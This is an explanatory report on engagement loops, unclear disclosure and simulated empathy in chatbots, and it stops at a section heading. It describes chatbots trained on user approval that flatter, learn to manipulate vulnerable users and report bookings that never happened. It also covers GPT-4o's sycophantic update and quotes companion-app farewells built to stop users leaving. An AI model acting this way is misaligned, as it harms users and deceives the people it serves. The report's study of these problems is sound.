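# Design risks in conversational AI: engagement loops, unclear disclosure and simulated empathy

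## What the three design risks are and why products have them

Conversational AI is software that people talk to in ordinary language, by typing or aloud. Most of it now runs on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of their input. Some products are general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people use for homework, code and recipes, and sometimes for company. Others are companion apps, such as Replika or Character.AI, which companies sell as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, distinguishes the two by how a conversation ends. An assistant answers the question and the session closes, while a companion is built around a continuing relationship. In practice the distinction is less clear, because many people confide in assistants too.

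Three features of these products worry researchers and regulators. The first is the engagement loop. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, which companies count in minutes, messages or return visits. In an engagement loop, part of the design prompts more use, and the added use strengthens that part of the design. The second is unclear disclosure. Disclosure means telling users that they are talking to a machine, and it is unclear when a product omits the notice, makes it hard to find, or contradicts it in conversation. The third is simulated empathy, which is language, voice or behaviour that expresses understanding and care, whether or not the system feels anything. None of these is harmful by definition. A language tutor that remembers a learner's mistakes also improves with use, and a kind reply to someone in distress is usually better than a cold one.

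An invented exchange shows how the three risks fit together. A woman tells Leo, a character in a companion app, that work was awful and that she is off to bed. Leo replies that it aches to hear this and has been thinking about her since lunch. She asks, half joking, whether somebody is typing all this. Leo answers, "I'm right here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asks what her manager did this time. She stays another half hour to explain. The app stores the details, and the next evening it sends a notification asking whether the manager has apologised. Leo's claim to ache is simulated empathy. The disclosure is unclear because Leo avoids her question about who is typing. The stored details and the notification form the engagement loop, since the more she confides, the better the app can prompt her to return.

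Each feature makes the others more effective. Caring words affect users more when they might come from a person, and users who feel cared for are less inclined to find out who is writing. Ending a conversation with someone who seems to need you also feels rude in a way that closing a search engine doesn't. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) call the commercial side of this the engagement-wellbeing paradox: people come to a companion app to feel less lonely, but the company can earn more if they keep needing it. Their argument about motive is theoretical and draws on marketing material and other researchers' studies, so it cannot establish how many users are harmed. They also acknowledge that companions may relieve loneliness and that users praise them for being patient and available at any hour.

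Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe a conflict between immediate and long-term well-being, which is harder to settle because the user's preferences shift during the relationship. Someone who wants ten more minutes with a chatbot every night may be content or hooked, and the wish alone is not enough to determine which.

### Why people respond socially to machines

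A plain notice would break the circle if people's feelings followed their beliefs. The history of chatbots suggests that they often do not.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the parts into a stock reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). Given "It seems that you hate me", a rule that matched "you" and "me" kept the word between them and produced "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or returned to something the user had said earlier. Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a client's statements back, because a therapist can seem to know nothing of the world without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears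 "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that this assumption, which the speaker supplies, preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood".

Visitors to Weizenbaum's office began confessing their problems to his program, ELIZA. According to IEEE Spectrum, visitors still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how ELIZA worked, and a secretary who had watched the whole project develop asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. These are one man's observations, without counts or a comparison group.

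In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed the idea that "computers are social actors" (CASA). In a 1994 study, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students then rated the computer, giving it an average of 5.6 if they did so on the same machine and 4.5 if they used an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine seemed to be sparing its feelings, though they denied this afterwards, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, an article on health apps.

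Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank twelve items for surviving in a desert and then exchange information about them with a computer. Some students were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. They found its information better and friendlier than the other students did, and moved their rankings closer to its own, although the computer gave everyone the same information. Naming the student and computer the "blue team" had no effect alone. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of such experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, without thinking about whether the rules fit.

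The strong version of this claim, that everyone does so automatically and always will, has not held up. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, where the original had ten per condition, and found no difference. The rating was 5.7 whether people gave it on the same machine or the other one. Heyselaar argues that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them, but concedes that people used to networked devices may have assumed that both computers shared the ratings and been polite to both.

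The result applies less to chatbots than it might seem, because the experimenters had stripped their computer of social cues. It even called itself "this computer" and never "I". A companion app has a name, remembers past conversations and uses endearments. Muldoon and Parke borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term *alief* for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. The term describes a user who knows that Leo is software and still feels bad about logging off. Heyselaar reasonably questions how long such feelings last, citing a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likable and less intimate with each conversation.

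### How chatbots earn money

Developers know about these responses and use them to sell products. Replika's developer markets it as "the AI companion who cares". In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they develop characters, use disclosures and make money from engagement. The FTC (2025) remarked that chatbots are generally designed to talk like a friend or confidant. However, how much a company gains from an extra hour of conversation depends on how it charges.

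A flat subscription brings in the same sum whether a user chats for ten minutes a month or ten hours, but the heavier user costs more to serve because every reply takes computing power. Subscription revenue depends on renewals, so the business has reason to want users attached but only a weak reason to want them to chat for long hours. Muldoon and Parke report that most companion apps give away a basic version and earn most of their revenue from subscriptions. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that this revenue comes to about three US cents per hour of use, and that social-media-style advertising could raise it fivefold.

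Advertising ties income to use more directly. If advertisers pay per view, each further exchange is another place to put an advertisement. If they pay per click, a short conversation about which tent to buy can be worth more than a long one about grief. ChatGPT has partly moved from charging advertisers per view to charging them per click, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements for adults on its free and cheapest paid tiers, and keep them away from sensitive topics such as mental health. It also promised that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". On those terms, an emotional conversation earns no advertising money itself, though it may bring the user back later with a question that does.

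A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged OpenAI's pledge on time spent harder to keep than its other promises about advertising. The temptation to break it has since grown with the company's advertising revenue, which reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Muldoon and Parke excluded general-purpose models from their analysis because their financial incentives were so different from those of companion apps. That difference is now smaller, although OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and fees that other companies pay to use its models in their software.

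Some companion apps sell in-app purchases tied to the user's relationship with a character. ByteDance's Chinese companion app Maoxiang sells a monthly plan for 25 yuan, story chapters, and a virtual currency called cat food at one yuan per hundred units. According to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), users spend about 15 minutes a day in the app, and one spent nearly 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) in three months. In Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation app that earns most of its money in the United States, users spend coins on food and gifts that raise a character's intimacy level, and a subscription makes the relationship advance faster. Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026) reports that the app's revenue reached $3 million in the 30 days to November 28, 2026. Revenue was nearly five times that of the previous 30 days, while downloads rose by about three quarters, which suggests that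 spending per user increased. These apps benefit from time and attachment because users who stay longer have more chances to buy, and the purchases mean more to users who are attached to a character.

Long conversations can also bankrupt the company that encourages them if they cost more than they earn. *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. According to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), Character.AI raised its monthly advertising revenue from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months but still lost $8 million a month, with computing making up 45% of its costs. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in the autumn of 2026.

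### How a chatbot gets its manner

A chatbot generates its replies during the conversation. Its manner comes from several layers of decisions, some of which a company can change in an afternoon.

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, after which it can imitate almost any voice, such as a lover's or a tax adviser's. They then train it on example conversations, written by people or other models, that demonstrate the desired behaviour. This second stage adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar replies more likely. If the examples open with sympathy, the model's replies will tend to as well.

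The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two replies human raters would prefer. It can also draw on users' thumbs-up clicks, and a company could also reward replies that get the user to write back. The model learns to produce replies that score well, even when the score is flawed. If raters like flattery, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

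After training, the company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally does not see. This prompt can make the same model act as a brisk assistant in one product and a jealous boyfriend in another. An instruction to stay in character at all times can also override the model's trained habit of disclosing that it is a machine. Memory is a store of notes about the user that the software feeds back into later conversations, which is how Leo knew about the manager.

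Finally, companies run A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of the product. Suppose one group gets a warmer greeting and more of its members return the following week. If the company measures success by return visits, it keeps the warmer greeting and starts the next test from there. An engagement loop can therefore arise without anyone planning one or making user attachment a goal.

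Keeping someone in a conversation is different from changing their opinions, so a small effect of hidden persuasion on opinions offers little reassurance about products that try to prolong conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against users' views on a universal basic income shifted those views by about 1 percentage point in eight weeks, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, since the subject never came up for 40% of the people in that group. A product that tries to prolong conversations has a chance every time someone is about to leave.

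### What each kind of evidence can show

An audit examines the product itself. Researchers send a chatbot prepared messages, or collect its replies to real users, and count how often it does something, such as claiming to be human. The count applies only to those messages and that version of the software, and it doesn't show how the behaviour affects people. Complaints are weaker evidence of the same kind. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of app-store reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika characters introducing sexual content without being asked. So many reports are hard to dismiss as a fluke, but researchers can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many conversations went well.

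Experiments can establish causes because they randomly assign people to different versions. A short experiment, like the 50-minute session with the desert rankings, measures an immediate reaction, perhaps to a situation that seldom occurs outside a laboratory. Velez and colleagues found a tenfold gap between one staged conversation and weeks of ordinary use, which is a reason not to read too much into such sessions.

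A randomised controlled trial over weeks can detect habits, growing dependence and fading novelty. It is expensive, and people drop out. Velez and colleagues assigned 3,160 participants to groups and had final answers from 2,566. They also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. That is sensible in a study of opinions, but it provides little evidence of whether a design would have kept people talking unpaid.

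Usage data, the logs that companies keep, show what very large numbers of people do outside research studies, but rarely establish cause and effect. If the heaviest users are also the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Companies also decide which figures to publish, which is one reason a regulator's power to demand answers matters.

Court filings can reveal material that outsiders could not otherwise obtain, such as complete chat logs and internal emails. But a complaint is one side's account, and its lawyers chose which messages to quote. Even genuine, complete logs cover only one person, and nobody can observe how that person's life would have gone without the chatbot.

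## GPT-4o: training a chatbot on user approval

A/B tests can create an engagement loop unintentionally, but Chai Research, which runs a companion app, built one deliberately and published its method in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI added a milder signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, to the training of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

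### How Chai chose its replies

On Chai, people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that people who find such a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Their system combined a chatbot with a smaller model that scored its replies before the user saw them. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model, which they trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

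The team relied on users' behaviour to teach the scorer which replies were good, instead of paying people to grade replies. The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and a record of what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if the conversation stopped there. A stricter version, which worked better, required two more messages from the user. The trained scorer could then use a new reply and the last part of the conversation to estimate the probability that the user would carry on.

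Because the chatbot picks words partly at random, it could then generate four different replies to the user's message at every turn. The scorer rated all four, and the app displayed the one with the highest rating. Suppose the woman who talks to Leo types that she is off to bed. A reply wishing her good night scores 0.3 and one asking what her manager did this time scores 0.8, so the app shows her the question. The app can therefore discourage users from leaving without anyone writing a rule to do so. The chatbot itself doesn't change, because the selection happens outside it.

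Chai tested the method on random groups of its own users. A scorer trained on 12 million examples raised the average number of messages per session by 51%, compared with the same chatbot without a scorer. The abstract puts the best gain at 70%, but the highest figure in the results is 54%, and about 16 points of that came from using a differently trained chatbot. In a 30-day test on new users, the team compared three scorers that predicted different things:

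| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These percentages are relative to having no scorer. If 100 of every 1,000 new users were active on day 30 without one, a 30% gain would raise that to 130. The scorer that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least, so time spent and return visits are different targets. Avoiding replies that annoyed people seems to have mattered more for loyalty than prolonging each session. Avoiding annoyance is a fairly benign way to keep customers, but the team measured only behaviour and ratings inside the app. They could not tell whether users returned because the stories were good or because evenings without the app had become hard.

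The random assignment makes it credible that the scorer caused the gains. Their exact sizes are less trustworthy because they are a company's own figures and the paper is visibly a draft, with the letter X in place of several numbers. Irvine and colleagues next wanted to use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the scorer in turn, which they called a "data fly-wheel". More chatting would produce more labels, and in their tests each tenfold increase in labels added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

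Training on other signals of approval can also change a chatbot in unexpected ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot product whose developers trained it to earn "Love" reactions and tested each version on at least a million prompts. Users left more of these reactions, but the version that gave them the most weight in training began to end conversations needlessly, perhaps because people like to respond to goodbyes with "Love".

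### Training on the most susceptible users

Chai selected among replies that its chatbot could already produce. Training on approval changes the model itself and can override the effects of earlier safety training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports a test of this using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and other language models that played the users. In each round, many simulated users gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely. The next round began with the altered model.

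In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them and gave practical advice. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with software that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to dislike hearing about errors. After training, the chatbot reported bookings that did not exist or asked whether the trip was a good idea.

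Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of the simulated users approved of harmful encouragement. The background text implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the first group and sound advice to everyone else.

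A company that read a random sample of those conversations would see good advice nearly every time. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but the chatbot sometimes then learned subtler manipulation.

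The experiment used simulated users and conversations of one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues decided which behaviour would earn approval and put the signs of vulnerability in text that the chatbot could read. Real users show such signs less clearly. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small minority of users if their clicks reward it for doing so. It did not measure how many real users would click that way.

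### The update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI revised the model's personality several times in that period. It began rolling out one revision on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and all users had it by Friday. Complaints followed at once. When a user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Worse, it endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to tone down this behaviour, and on Monday, 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

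OpenAI published its explanation that week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's engineers train models on several reward signals at once, which score whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and likeable, and decide how much each signal counts. The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when the engineers tested it separately. Together, in the company's early assessment, they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

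An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with flattery. The primary signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 70% of the total and clicks for 30%, the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 60% and 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Each signal's scores stayed the same, but a modest shift in weight reversed which reply training makes more likely, and training applies that reversal across a huge number of conversations. OpenAI did not publish its real weights or say what its primary signal measured.

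The sycophancy got through every stage of OpenAI's review before launch. The automatic tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, but none measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, rather than flattery of users who wanted praise. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of people in an A/B test, and they liked it.

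The A/B test result should have carried little weight, because the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and so were likely to favour the same fault that the training had rewarded. Only the staff who tried the model by hand had an independent view. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several worried more about its tone and style. The company trusted its numbers over their impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

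### Return visits as a goal

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025. They reported that engineers had made many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful by testing their intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced detailed tracking of use in 2023, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

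This resembles Chai's selection on a larger scale. While Chai's app chose the best of four replies, OpenAI chose the best of a handful of models, partly based on how often people returned. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure, telling the newspaper that people returning shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but flattery can also increase repeat use.

The two accounts differ over the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three of these employees recalled a channel on the company's messaging system for discussing sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never entered the formal test results, but the warning in the newspaper's account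 sounds much clearer than a feeling that something was off.

They also differ over the fix. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a late-March update, known internally as GG, which the company kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the chatbot too sycophantic. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people using one he had also criticised.

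OpenAI's account is good evidence about the added reward signal, the missing test and the decision to overrule its testers, because these admissions embarrass the company. It is weaker evidence of motive, since return visits appear only as "usage patterns" in a list of A/B measures. The newspaper provides more on motive, but its key detail about HH comes from unnamed employees. Together, the two accounts support the claim that users' clicks shaped the model and that return visits helped decide which version the company released. Neither shows that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on return visits.

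OpenAI also kept using the measure after the incident. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's later pledge not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT does not cover that goal, since a person who opens the app for two minutes a day still counts as a daily user.

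Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some families have sued OpenAI. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain problems that continued through the spring and summer. Older and newer versions may have contributed, but the extent can't be determined from a collection of cases.

### Experiments on flattery and apology

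The April version was an extreme, but milder flattery was already common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. A second test used thousands of statements about harmful or dishonest acts. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act. The forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms, although the team got similar results with other judges.

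The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models, according to a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The version of GPT-4o they used was from November 2024, before the update that caused the outcry. Users noticed sycophancy in April because it had suddenly increased so much.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The table shows the difference in ratings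 between the approving and disapproving versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller, but still present, when people discussed their own lives, which they knew more about than the chatbot did. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% better, trusted their source 6 to 9% more and, in the live conversation, were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Nobody checked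 whether participants actually used the chatbot again or apologised to the other person.

Two of the null results are relevant to product design. Warm wording changed participants' judgement of the quarrel no more than machine-like wording did, so a company could make its chatbot sound less warm without fixing the problem. Participants trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it, but the approval swayed them as much as when they believed a person had written it.

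The live experiment's weak point is that it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in results could come from criticism softening people, with flattery adding little. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so the disapproving chatbot had no better grounds for its verdict than the approving one.

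*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which includes two members of the same team, comes closest to a replication. It adds the missing neutral chatbot, using a second step to strip validating language from the replies. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that part of the original effect came from the scolding, though it isn't a failed replication, because the questions differed from those in the earlier experiments.

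Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions, on topics where uncritical support could do some harm. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. These effects are small, and the two groups spent equal time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing human contact with the flattering chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as the humans in their lives did and took less effort.

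In another of their experiments, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for three messages each, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but did not rate its advice as more useful. Three messages give only a first impression, and a month-long trial of warm chatbots found that first impressions overstate their lasting appeal.

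Both teams ran their conversations on GPT-4o. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a newer, small model from OpenAI. With no special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on a set of questions about language research. When users kept pushing a wrong answer to factual questions, its accuracy was 60%. An instruction to put accuracy above agreement raised that to 82%, and an instruction to flatter cut it to 9%. A single paragraph in a system prompt can therefore remove a good part of the problem, at least in a model of this size.

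Roughly 400 people either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its comments on their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, but they liked the versions designed to flatter no more than the ordinary model. Each study had about 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed a small preference. Still, the results suggest that companies lose approval by making a chatbot blunt and gain little by making it more flattering than it already is. The people who worked on emails wrote equally good ones whichever version they used.

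### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

By 2025, companies had already changed or shut down chatbots that people loved. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in 2023, many users described the change as the death of their companion. They grieved, and felt betrayed by a company that had sold them a relationship and then altered their companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews a study of that episode and another of the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. Some Soulmate users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned it as they would a person. OpenAI's staff had encountered such attachment even earlier, when Replika was a customer. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was foreseen".

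Unlike the companion apps Replika and Soulmate, ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant, and OpenAI treated its models as replaceable. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. In the launch demonstration, staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student wrote that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

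Users had practical objections as well as grief. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it as a tool, for example in their work. Some users had put a lot of time into learning to get good results from GPT-4o and found its successor less inventive. One of them had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Another user, who wrote "I don't care if your new model is smarter," found the new model unpleasant to deal with.

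Many also objected on principle that they had paid for a choice of models and the company had taken it away without asking. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai calls this loss of choice a key catalyst that turned private complaints into a protest about rights. The data don't fully support that claim, since they only show which words occur together in posts at one moment. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users.

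Wu, an independent researcher, gathered 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The dispute had widened after OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had selected. A person who had chosen GPT-4o for company could therefore lose it when the conversation became personal. An OpenAI employee worsened the dispute by posting that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. Wu concludes that a newer model replaces an older one for its users only if it preserves what they valued in the older one, and that companies should consider users' experience before they retire a model.

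*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, interprets the campaign more harshly, as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement, which makes their devotion a reason for concern. This view has some merit, given that GPT-4o's manner came from training on user approval. But it goes too far if it lets a company dismiss any satisfied customer's complaint as a symptom. The professional who lost a working method and the subscriber who lost a feature had ordinary grievances.

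OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that share at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The percentage may understate the model's following because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, so most users could not have chosen it.

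Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts, as a diary does. She expected most healthy users to cope with the loss, and some to grieve as they would for a close friend. Nobody has measured how many belong to each group.

Some users tried to rebuild the model through the API, which lets outside software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that GPT-4o would remain available there, but users could recover only part of what they had lost. The API version that followed ChatGPT's changes disappeared four days after the retirement, according to Wu. The latest fixed copy dates from November 2024, so it lacks all the changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o's personality in 2025.

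## Companion apps: messages that keep users from leaving

Chai's scorer favoured replies that got users to write back, which is hardest when the user has just said goodbye. In 2025 Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes and whether those responses keep people talking.

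Users can end a conversation by closing the app, so the team first checked whether they say goodbye to chatbots. In three datasets, users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. They said goodbye more often after long conversations, and more than half the time on some apps, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas told the Gazette that a farewell is a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave, and that the maker of an app that earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on it.

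### Six apps and 1,200 farewells

The team audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the mental wellness app Flourish. A language model played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent an ordinary farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, using a new account or conversation each time so that the app could not draw on earlier conversations. Two people then sorted the replies and found six tactics for keeping the user from leaving.

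| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
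| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had said nothing about leaving. | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The researchers' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The paper's abstract gave 43% in the first version and now gives 37%.

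Chai had the lowest rate of clingy farewells among the five apps, although it had openly trained its system to prolong conversations. A company can pursue engagement without such farewells, since a good story can also make people write back. The rates are only loosely comparable because the researchers tested the apps differently. They talked to a newly created Replika, to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and to Chai through an interface meant for other software. Users can write their own characters on Character.AI, so its rate depends partly on which characters were popular.

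The audit shows that these apps readily produce such lines after only four exchanges and without provocation. It doesn't measure how often real users see them. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the users' messages were machine-written and only the apps' replies were real. A person who has talked to the same character for months might get more or less pleading than these simulated new users did.

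### What the replies did to 1,161 people

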